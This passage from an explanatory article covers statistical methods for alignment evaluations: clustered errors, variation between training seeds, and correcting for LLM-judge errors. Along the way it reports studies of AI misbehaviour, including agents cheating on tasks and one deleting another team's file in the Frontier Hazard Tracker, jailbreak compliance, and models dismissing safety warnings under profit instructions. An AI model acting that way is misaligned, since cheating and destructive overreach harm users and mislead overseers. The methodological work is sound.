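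$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 + 0.10/10}{50}} \approx 0.037.$$

The standard error is 5.7 points with one answer per scenario, 4.7 with two and 3.7 with ten. Collecting more answers cannot bring it below 3.5 points, because the set contains only 50 scenarios.

A researcher who puts all 500 responses into the simple formula gets a standard error of 1.8 points, which would be right for 500 different scenarios but is half the correct figure here. Averaging the answers to each scenario first, then computing the standard error from the 50 averages, corrects this.

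Another common mistake is to report only the spread between repeated runs of the test, which reflects prediction noise alone. For the invented data, that would give 1.4 points. Messing found this practice in several well-known benchmarks, and quotes a document in which OpenAI resamples a model's attempts at each problem and admits that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, also bases its published intervals on reruns. These intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models on the leaderboard. When Messing recalculated them to allow for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to its tools, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

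Even when rerun noise is the right quantity to report, the spread of a few total scores is a poor estimate of it. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-question test. An estimate based on how much the answers to each question varied had a variance about 500 times smaller than one based on the five total scores. The per-question method assumes that random variation is independent across questions, so it fails for training seeds, which can change many answers at once.

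Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, removes the within-scenario part of the variance, but Miller shows why this often fails to reduce the total. Take a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. The between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly where its chance was above 50% and always incorrectly where it was below. The within-question part vanishes, but the between-question part triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Wang observed much the same shift in real models on a test of code reasoning, where the between-question part made up most of the variance at a temperature of 0.2 and the within-question part made up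 most of it at 0.8, with similar totals.

A more serious objection for alignment is that a model that misbehaves one time in ten in a given scenario could look perfectly safe at temperature zero, although users who run it at its normal setting would still encounter the misbehaviour. When the answer is a single word, Miller recommends reading the model's probability for that word directly, which removes the within-question noise without changing the model's behaviour. Most alignment scenarios call for long answers or a series of actions, so repeated sampling is usually the only option.

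### When repetition pays

Repeated answers help a paired comparison more than they help a single rate. Once the researcher subtracts one arm from the other, the between-scenario variance that remains is the variance of the intervention's effect, which Miller writes as $\omega^2$. A scenario that is equally tempting under both prompts adds nothing to it. With $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ for the average within-scenario variances of the two arms,

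$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}}.$$

Suppose the principles in the invented study also have a between-scenario variance of 0.06, which leaves about 0.046 within scenarios. Randomness in one arm's answers is independent of randomness in the other's, so the whole covariance of 0.056 must come from the scenarios. This makes $\omega^2$ equal to 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.112, or 0.008. Nearly all the noise in the difference therefore comes from variation within scenarios, which repetition reduces.

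| Invented design | Standard error of the instruction's rate | Standard error of the paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, one answer each | 5.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 50 scenarios, ten answers each | 3.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 500 scenarios, one answer each | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |

If the gap stayed at 8 points, ten answers per arm to each of the original 50 scenarios would give an interval of about 4 to 12 points, and the team could report a real improvement. New scenarios would be slightly better, but they take far longer to write than extra answers take to collect. This result assumes that the principles work about equally well in every scenario. If they prevented harm in some scenarios and caused it in others, $\omega^2$ would be larger and repetition would help less. The team can check the assumption by estimating $\omega^2$ from the repeated answers.

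On capability tests, Wang found that within-question noise usually exceeds between-question noise in paired comparisons. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 problems. An unpaired comparison of two typical models that each solve about half of them needs a gap of 11 points for significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also used 500 software problems to compare two training runs that started from the same model. An unpaired analysis did not distinguish them. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of each model) raised it to 3.5. Two prompts given to one model are probably at least as similar as two training runs, so alignment comparisons may also benefit from pairing and averaging, but this needs to be checked against the data.

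Messing and Wang seem to reach opposite conclusions because they estimated different quantities. Messing estimated each model's own accuracy, so the variation between questions counts in full. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, repeating every question three times wasted two-thirds of the budget, and using it for more questions and then for varied prompts roughly halved the error. Wang estimated differences between models, where much of the variation between questions cancels.

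### Related scenarios

Suppose now that the 50 invented scenarios were really ten scenarios, each in five rewordings. Rewordings of one scenario tend to get the same response, and statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster. Let every cluster have $m$ items, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one score, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two scores in the same cluster. The total of a cluster then has variance

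$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. It shows how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent items. Dividing the number of items by it gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. With five rewordings and a correlation of 0.5,

$$1 + (5-1) \times 0.5 = 3, \qquad \frac{50}{3} \approx 17.$$

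The standard error of the instruction's 20% rate would be 9.8 percentage points, compared with 5.7 from the simple formula. More rewordings would hardly help, because at this correlation ten scenarios can never provide the information of more than 20 independent items, however many versions a language model writes. Turning 50 original scenarios into 500 variants would give the equivalent of about 91 independent items.

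Repeated answers to the same scenario form a cluster, so the same arithmetic applies. Their correlation is the between-scenario share of the variance, which is 0.06/0.16, or 0.375, in the invented data. With ten answers per scenario, the design effect is about 4.4, so 500 responses give as much information as about 114 independent ones, and the standard error is again 3.7 points.

Real correlations vary a good deal. Miller measured how much standard errors grew on three public tests after allowing for clusters.

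| Test | Questions | Clusters | Correct standard error ÷ simple one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (arithmetic in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect. MGSM's 2,500 questions therefore provided about as much information as 700 independent ones, and DROP's 9,622 only as much as about 1,000. The reduction was much smaller for RACE-H, partly because each passage has only three or four questions.

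The researcher does not have to know $\rho$ in advance. Miller's clustered standard error estimates the effect of the grouping from the data. For paired differences $d_{i,c}$, where $c$ labels the cluster, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(\sum_{i \in c} (d_{i,c} - \bar d)\right)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring. If all five rewordings of a scenario favour the principles by more than average, their deviations add together and the standard error grows, whereas deviations in opposite directions cancel. A comparison depends on the correlation between differences, which may be weaker than the correlation between scores because subtraction removes whatever difficulty the rewordings share. With as few as ten clusters, the formula tends to underestimate the standard error. Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26,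 from the t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, partly corrects for this.

Another method is to resample whole clusters. Kaplan wrote 30 questions to test a model for self-interested behaviour and put each in six paraphrases, making 180 prompts. To find a confidence interval, a program draws 30 questions at random from the 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all six paraphrases of every question it draws. It recalculates the result, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling the 180 prompts one by one would treat the paraphrases as new questions. If results on paraphrases of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts would give about as much information as 51 independent ones. The paraphrases still reduce the risk that a finding depends on one choice of words.

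Both methods require each item to belong to a single cluster. The 92 pairs of research proposals in the *TASTE* benchmark do not meet this condition, because one pair may share its first proposal with some pairs and its second with others.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model, also called a mixed model, can handle such overlaps. It describes each score as an overall average plus a separate adjustment for everything that might have shifted it. Messing uses one with adjustments for the item, the wording of the prompt, the judge, the temperature and their combinations. Fitting the model gives a variance for each source. With $N$ items, $V$ prompt wordings and $M$ judges, the main terms in the variance of the average score are

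$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{judge}}}{NM} + \dots$$

Each term shrinks only when the researcher adds more of what causes it. A study with one judge and one prompt leaves two of these terms at full size, even with a million items. Messing showed this with 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers. Nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt had about the right coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time.

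Across Messing's demonstrations, the usual standard errors were 40 to 60% smaller than the corrected ones, so a correct interval would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the usual one.

Widening the error bars that much in every comparison of two arms would be a mistake. Messing's figures concern average scores, whereas a shared judge distorts a difference only if it treats the two arms unequally, perhaps by giving higher scores to answers that mention principles. Messing's model leaves out this interaction between the judge and the system being tested, so we cannot tell from the paper how much wider the interval for a difference should be.

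Hierarchical models also make assumptions that simpler methods avoid. Messing's version assumes that the adjustments follow normal distributions, and it estimates variances poorly from only a few examples. With three prompt wordings, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 80 to 90% of the time, unless Messing widened them by simulating new data from the fitted model. For two arms on one set of items, clustered standard errors are easier to check and usually sufficient. The hierarchical model is worth the extra trouble when researchers vary several things at once or want to know which of them to increase.

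### Twenty-five scenarios

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI models that illustrates why the structure of a test matters. It measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that each variant of a scenario runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

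The five repetitions make each scenario's rate more precise, but they do not add scenarios. The precision of the average depends on how the cheating is distributed across scenarios, which cannot be determined from the average alone. If Gemini 4 Neon cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, its average would be exactly 8.0%. The standard error would be about 5.4 points, because another 25 scenarios might easily include none or four of that kind. If Neon instead cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, the standard error would be at most 2.4 points.

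The difference between the top two models means very little. Astra's 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which it cheated in a fifth of its runs, and Sol's 1.1% from one in which it cheated in slightly more than a quarter. Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even in the worst case, with all-or-nothing cheating and only 11 independent environments, the standard error of its 62-point gap from Astra would be about 15 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. The 10.6-point gap between Neon and Hydrogen is harder to interpret because it could be barely more than one standard error or well over two.

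Because every model faces the same 25 scenarios, a paired analysis could settle many of these cases. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but it could publish each model's cheating rate in "scenario 1" to "scenario 25", with each scenario's environment labeled, without revealing the items. Readers could then compute the paired differences and cluster them by environment.

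## Variation between training runs

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a team can compare two prompts on a single model. But each run of a training method produces a new model, and all of that model's answers reflect what it happened to learn in that run. The answers therefore form a cluster, like answers to rewordings of one scenario. If a study trains only one model per arm, it has one cluster per arm, and researchers cannot estimate from its data how much results vary between runs.

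Suppose the invented team fine-tunes one copy of the model on documents that explain its principles and another on documents that repeat the one-line instruction. The two copies misbehave in 12% and 20% of scenarios, the same rates as under the two prompts. With enough scenarios, the team can be almost certain that these two models differ. But the claim that training on principles works better is about all the models the two methods could produce, and the team has tested only one from each.

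### What changes from run to run

Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the seed fixes the adapter's random starting values and the order of the training examples. Each update builds on the ones before it, so small early differences can grow.

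Reusing a seed does not always reproduce a model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated one model's pretraining (its initial training on a large body of text) twice more from the original seed. The new models resembled the original only slightly more than models with other seeds did, because graphics processors do not always perform the same calculation in the same way.

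Identical scores from different seeds are a reason to check the code, because a bug can hide the variation between runs. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a bug kept the seed from reaching the code that ordered the training data. Runs with different seeds therefore produced identical models, and one method scored exactly 51.18% three times. After the researchers fixed the bug, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.2 points for one method to more than 1.7 for others.

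### The variance of a trained arm

Suppose an arm has $S$ trained models, and each answers the same $n$ scenarios $K$ times. The answers are nested within models, and the variance of the arm's average rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{item}}}{Sn} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{SnK}.$$

The third term covers scenarios that are unusually tempting for one trained model but not for its siblings. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, uses this formula for small game-playing agents, with maps in place of scenarios. For two equally variable arms that share their scenarios, the item term again reduces to $\omega^2$, the variance of the effect, and the difference between the arms has variance

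$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{S} + \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{item}}}{Sn} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{SnK}.$$

More scenarios shrink every term except the first, which depends only on the number of trained models.

Suppose a team compares two training recipes, and the scores from repeated runs of each have a standard deviation of 4 points. With one model per arm and unlimited scenarios, the standard error of the difference is $4\sqrt{2}$, or 5.7 points. Two models from the *same* recipe would differ by 8 points or more about 16% of the time. With three models per arm, the standard error falls to $4\sqrt{2/3}$, or 3.3 points. Because the team has to estimate the spread from only six models, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. A gap must therefore exceed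 about 9 points to be statistically significant, however many scenarios the team uses.

| Trained models per arm | Smallest significant gap | True gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.2 points | 22.6 points |
| 3 | 9.1 points | 12.3 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 8.1 points |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 5.3 points |
| 20 | 2.6 points | 3.6 points |

The table assumes a standard deviation of 4 points and unlimited scenarios. Even then, the team would need about five models per arm to have a good chance of detecting a true 8-point difference.

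Adding training runs can also lower the standard error more than adding scenarios, while using fewer answers. With the variances from the earlier invented example, excluding the run-by-scenario term, increasing the scenarios from 50 to 5,000 with one model per arm lowers the standard error from 7.9 points to 5.7. Using three models per arm, each answering the original 50 scenarios once, lowers it to 4.7.

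The simplest way to analyse such data is to average each model's score over all the scenarios and then compare the averages, treating each trained model as one observation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) offers a more general method, the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples training runs and test items together. It still needs more than a handful of runs, because resampling three models misses any kind of model not represented among them.

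### How large the variation is

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless general-purpose data sets. They repeated each combination of model and data set with five seeds and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each fine-tuned model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, harmfulness scores for the same combination ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

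Some of that nine-point range comes from random sampling of the answers, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. But every model answered the same 440 requests, so answer sampling alone would give a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five scores would typically span less than 5 points. The seed probably accounts for much of the rest. This was the widest range that Fraser and colleagues found, so the typical range is narrower.

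Their main finding holds despite this noise, since fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. The Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with one model might have concluded the opposite.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks fine-tuning a model to reason in Greek and comparing training data before they measured the variation between runs. When they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item test, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. The repeat runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

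They put the sampling error of the test at ±3.4 points and describe the training variance as roughly twice as large. This is a loose comparison of spreads in points. If 3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs is about two and a half times that. Three runs are also too few to estimate the true spread precisely, and the 95% interval for it is 2.3 to 27.7 points. By the same method, Kaplan's two nearly identical results for harmful advice are compatible with a standard deviation from 0.1 to 6.8 points.

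The low score of 68.7 may also reflect a distinct kind of failure rather than ordinary scatter. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that perhaps one run in three fails this way. If so, a set of three runs would include no failures about 30% of the time, and the recipe would then look stable. For a safety method, an occasional bad model could matter more than the average score.

Other measures varied little between the same three runs. Every model reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. Yet the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A team therefore cannot use the variation in accuracy between seeds to estimate the variation in misbehaviour.

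The number of runs a comparison needs also depends on how the researcher summarises each run. Reveron-Fonseca trained 60 agents and tested each one repeatedly. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success rate. Comparing yes-or-no verdicts on whether each agent had learned the task would have taken about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variance in those verdicts came from randomness in the test. Counting how many trained models "pass" a safety threshold may waste information in the same way.

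### The base model is also one draw

Fine-tuning studies usually start from one pretrained model, so their repeated runs don't show how much results vary between pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues measured the variation from both stages. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data recipes, then gave each model the same safety training with two different seeds, producing 150 models of a billion parameters each. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with an interval of 16% to 59% for the pretraining run.

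With one model per recipe, the standard error of a recipe's rate was 3.44 points, about as large as the true differences between recipes. A comparison of two recipes through one model each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. With $P$ pretraining runs and $F$ later runs from each, the variance due to training is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pretraining}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{later}}}{PF}.$$

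Splitting the total standard deviation of 3.44 points in the reported proportions gives standard deviations of roughly 2.7 points for pretraining and 2.1 points for the later training. The mean of three later runs from one base model would then have a standard error of about 3.0 points, compared with about 2.0 points for one later run from each of three base models.

This matters less when both arms fine-tune the same base model, because its general tendency to misbehave affects both and largely cancels out. One method may still suit that base model unusually well, but trying both methods on several base models addresses this. Giving both arms the same seed may achieve little, since Chang and colleagues found that pretraining runs that shared only their initial weights or only their data order were not detectably more alike than runs that shared neither.

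### What three runs can establish

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety-training method in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests from a second model that keeps finding new ways to make them. The paper compares this method with an earlier one, MAGIC, using three seeds per method on one 7-billion-parameter model, and reports the result for every seed. The intervals below use those results and the multiplier of 2.78.

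| Measure | MAGIC, mean (standard deviation) | DACE, mean (standard deviation) | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, WildJailbreak | 19.7% (1.6) | 6.9% (0.7) | −12.8 points (−15.6 to −10.1) |
| Harmful requests answered, DAN | 4.5% (0.4) | 0.5% (0.2) | −4.0 points (−4.7 to −3.3) |
| Wins in a test of general helpfulness | 33.2% (1.1) | 36.0% (0.7) | +2.8 points (0.7 to 4.9) |
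| Correct answers to hard science questions | 30.7% (0.3) | 32.3% (1.0) | +1.6 points (−0.1 to 3.3) |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 94.2% (0.5) | 94.1% (0.2) | 0.0 points (−0.9 to 0.8) |

The reductions in harmful answers are far larger than the seed noise. Yu and colleagues treat the difference on harmless requests as noise, and they call the gain in helpfulness real but the smallest of the margins they rely on. The result on the science questions is borderline, because all three DACE models beat all three MAGIC models but the interval includes zero. They did not run multiple seeds on their two other base models, and most of their other tables come from single runs.

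*Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) is stricter, stating that three runs per setting are too few to establish statistical significance. This is reasonable because a test that uses only the ranking of scores cannot give a p-value below 0.10 with three runs per arm. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and the groups separate completely in two of them. With four runs per arm, the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

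The intervals in the table avoid this limit by relying on the assumption that scores are normally distributed across runs. That assumption seems safe enough for a 12.8-point gap when runs of the same recipe differ by one or two points. It is a weak basis for the 2.8-point gap, especially if some recipes occasionally fail outright.

### When retraining costs too much

Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time, so few teams can repeat that stage. Fine-tuning takes much less compute, but the total grows with the number of models and methods. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of seven models on its own improved answers to sensitive questions, but lacked the resources to run several seeds for all seven. For two of the models, they instead kept the trained adapter fixed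 and sampled new answers to 50 prompts five times. One model's answers beat the original model's in 86% to 96% of cases, and the other's did so in 66% to 76%.

This check estimates only the last term of the variance formula. Manoranjan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not replace retraining. A partial repeat might have been feasible, because the largest model took about five hours to fine-tune on four graphics cards and two more runs would have taken about ten hours.

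Most results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) come from single models, but in one case the researchers repeated the final fine-tuning five times from the same partly trained model. This measures the variation from the last stage but not any from the stage before it. Another way to limit the number of runs is to repeat only the baseline arm and assume that the new method is equally variable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend repeating a run before comparing any variants, because the variation between repeats shows which differences are worth pursuing.

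Some teams test more models and data sets instead of repeating each run with more seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations. A pattern that recurs across many combinations is unlikely to be seed noise, but a surprising result in one of them might be. The researchers note that their error bars leave out variation between runs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five seeds for models of up to 20 billion parameters and one seed for models with 70 billion. The standard deviation of the effects often exceeded their average, so the paper's main measure was the share of runs in which misalignment fell. A few extreme runs have little effect on that share, but it doesn't show how bad those runs were.

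A single run per arm can support a claim about a very large effect if the spread between runs of similar recipes is known. With a standard deviation of 4 points, a gap would need to exceed about 11 points, so the hypothetical 8-point gap would not qualify. One run can also prove that a recipe can produce a certain behaviour. A developer releasing one particular model can describe its behaviour without training any others, but the next model from the same recipe will need its own test.

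## Errors made by the judge

Every rate so far has been the share of responses that a judge marked as harmful. In most alignment studies that judge is now a language model, because paying people to read thousands of responses is too expensive. The formulas in the earlier sections treat the judge's verdicts as correct, so their error bars don't include the uncertainty from its mistakes.

### Sensitivity and specificity

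A judge can miss a harmful response or raise a false alarm over a harmless one. Its sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it flags a response that is truly harmful. Its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a response that is truly harmless. Researchers usually take the truth to be what careful human raters would decide. If the true misbehaviour rate is $p$, the judge reports a rate $r$ made up of correct flags and false alarms:

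$$r = \mathrm{Se}\,p + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p) = (1-\mathrm{Sp}) + (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\,p.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$p = \frac{r + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}.$$

The denominator is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often.

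Suppose the judge in the invented study has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so $J$ is 0.75. The correction lowers the principles' rate from 12% to 9.3% but leaves the instruction's at 20%, because at that rate the judge makes as many misses as false alarms. This judge overstates harm rates below 20% and understates those above it.

The overstatement is worst when misbehaviour is rare. If the true rate were 1%, this judge would flag nearly 6% of responses, and six of every seven flags would be false alarms. People can review every flagged response and remove the false alarms, but they won't find the harmful responses that the judge missed, so the corrected rate will be a fifth below the true rate.

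### How judge error distorts a comparison

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms, the false alarms cancel and the gap shrinks by a factor of $J$:

$$r_1 - r_2 = J\,(p_1 - p_2).$$

With this judge, a true gap of 10.7 points (20% versus 9.3%) appears as 8 points. The better arm still looks better, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) calls this the benign case. The judge's errors do reduce statistical power, however, since detecting the gap would take about 169 scenarios per arm with a perfect judge but takes 326 with this one. Dividing the observed gap by $J$ restores its size but increases its standard error in the same proportion, so a non-significant result remains non-significant.

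Unequal errors are more dangerous, and interventions can easily cause them by changing the tone or length of responses. The invented principles might lead the model to discuss possible harms at length before declining, and the judge might mistake some of that discussion for harm. Suppose the true rate is 12% in both arms and the sensitivity is 0.80 in both, but the specificity is 0.95 under the instruction and only 0.90 under the principles. The observed rates are then

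$$0.80 \times 0.12 + 0.05 \times 0.88 = 14.0\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.80 \times 0.12 + 0.10 \times 0.88 = 18.4\%.$$

The principles look 4.4 points worse although they make no difference. With about 1,100 scenarios per arm, the team would have an 80% chance of reporting this false gap as significant, and a larger study would raise that chance. Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most responses are harmless. A five-point drop in sensitivity would have changed the observed rate by only 0.6 points.

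According to *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the bias in a comparison depends on the difference in signed error between the arms. An arm's signed error is its false alarms minus its misses, as a share of all responses. A judge's overall accuracy does not reveal this bias. For example, a judge could be 90% accurate in both arms but make only false alarms in one and only misses in the other, and the measured gap between the arms would then be off by 20 percentage points.

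### The calibration sample

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from a calibration sample, a set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. They put the estimates into the Rogan–Gladen formula and calculate an interval that allows for error in the calibration as well as in the test. For misbehaviour, the variance of the corrected rate is

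$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of judged responses, and the calibration sample contains $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless ones. Only more human labels can shrink the last two terms.

Suppose the hypothetical team labels 200 extra responses from the instruction arm and finds 40 harmful and 160 harmless. The standard error of the 20% rate rises from 5.7 points to 7.9. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of new responses, the standard error would still be 2.5 points, giving a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

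Lee and colleagues simulated tests with 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels. Their 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whereas the interval from raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few true rates. They also give an example in which about 200 labels make the interval less than 10 percentage points wide. In this example, the judge passes 30% of answers as correct, but it would pass that many by mistake even if every answer were wrong. The corrected estimate is therefore zero, and the interval is narrower because it cannot extend below zero. If the same judge passed 50%, their formula would give a width of about 21 points.

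Calibration is not always worthwhile, because the team can also estimate the rate from the human labels alone. For the invented instruction arm, 200 labels alone give a standard error of 2.8 points, and adding unlimited judge verdicts lowers it only to 2.5. For the principles arm, with a rate of 9.3%, the labels alone give a smaller standard error (2.1 points against 2.3). By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity cannot beat the labels at any true rate unless it is right about 85% of the time, and at a true rate of 12% it has to be right about 92% of the time. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, one was. A team with only 50 responses per arm should have people read them all.

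### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the same two ingredients without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the responses, and the judge grades all of them. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar h_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar r_{\text{all}} - \bar r_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $\bar h$ is the rate according to people, $\bar r$ is the rate according to the judge, and $\lambda$ is a weight. In the original method $\lambda$ is 1. Suppose, in another invented case, that the judge flags 20% of 5,000 responses. In a random 200 of them it flags 22%, while people find 18% harmful. The estimate is 18 + (20 − 22), or 16%.

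In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the labelled sample measures the judge's systematic error, and each further judged response reduces the variance (*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026). A later version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$, the weight on the judge's scores, from the data. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the plain average of the human labels, so in large samples a poor judge does little to worsen the estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the conditions under which PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

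Lee and colleagues show that the older correction remains unbiased when the calibration sample has a different share of harmful responses from the test, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI lacks this advantage because it needs a labelled sample that represents the responses under test. A team comparing two arms can easily get such a sample by picking scenarios at random and having people label the responses from both arms. The team can then apply PPI to the differences, a calculation that evalstats automates.

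### Certifying a low failure rate

Sometimes the question is whether a model's failure rate lies below a fixed tolerance. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start by assuming that it does not, and certify the model only if the judged rate is low enough to reject that assumption. Suppose the tolerance is 10%. With the invented judge, a true rate of 10% would appear as 12.5%. The judged rate has to fall below that figure by a margin that covers error in both the test and the calibration:

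$$c = r_\alpha - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{r_\alpha(1-r_\alpha)}{n} + \frac{\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the tolerance, $r_\alpha$ is the 12.5%, and 1.645 limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model to about 5%. With 10,000 judged responses and 200 labelled ones, 20 of them harmful, the cut-off $c$ is 9.6%, which corresponds to a true rate of 6.2%. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true rate of 9.3% would be low enough to pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from not knowing these rates exactly the "Oracle gap".

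In this example the 10,000 verdicts are useless, since a test on the 200 human labels alone would certify the model at an observed rate below 6.5%. Feng and colleagues prove that the rarer failures are, the better the judge must be to be worth using. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, their judge-based test beat a test on the labels alone when the judge was reliable, and PPI usually did better still. They accept their test's lower power because it shows what kind of mistakes a judge makes, which helps in choosing one. They warn that their normal approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

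### Safeguards against unequal errors

The simplest precaution is to hide from the judge which arm a response came from. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether an instruction to maximise profit makes models dismiss warning signs, such as a rising number of workplace accidents. Across 3,600 trials on eight models, the instruction raised the share of dismissive responses by 6.8 percentage points. Because a model's written reasoning might mention profit and reveal the arm, the study graded every trial again with the reasoning hidden, and the effect was 6.7 points. The answers could still contain clues, as could a response that quotes the invented principles, so hiding the arm reduces this bias but doesn't rule it out.

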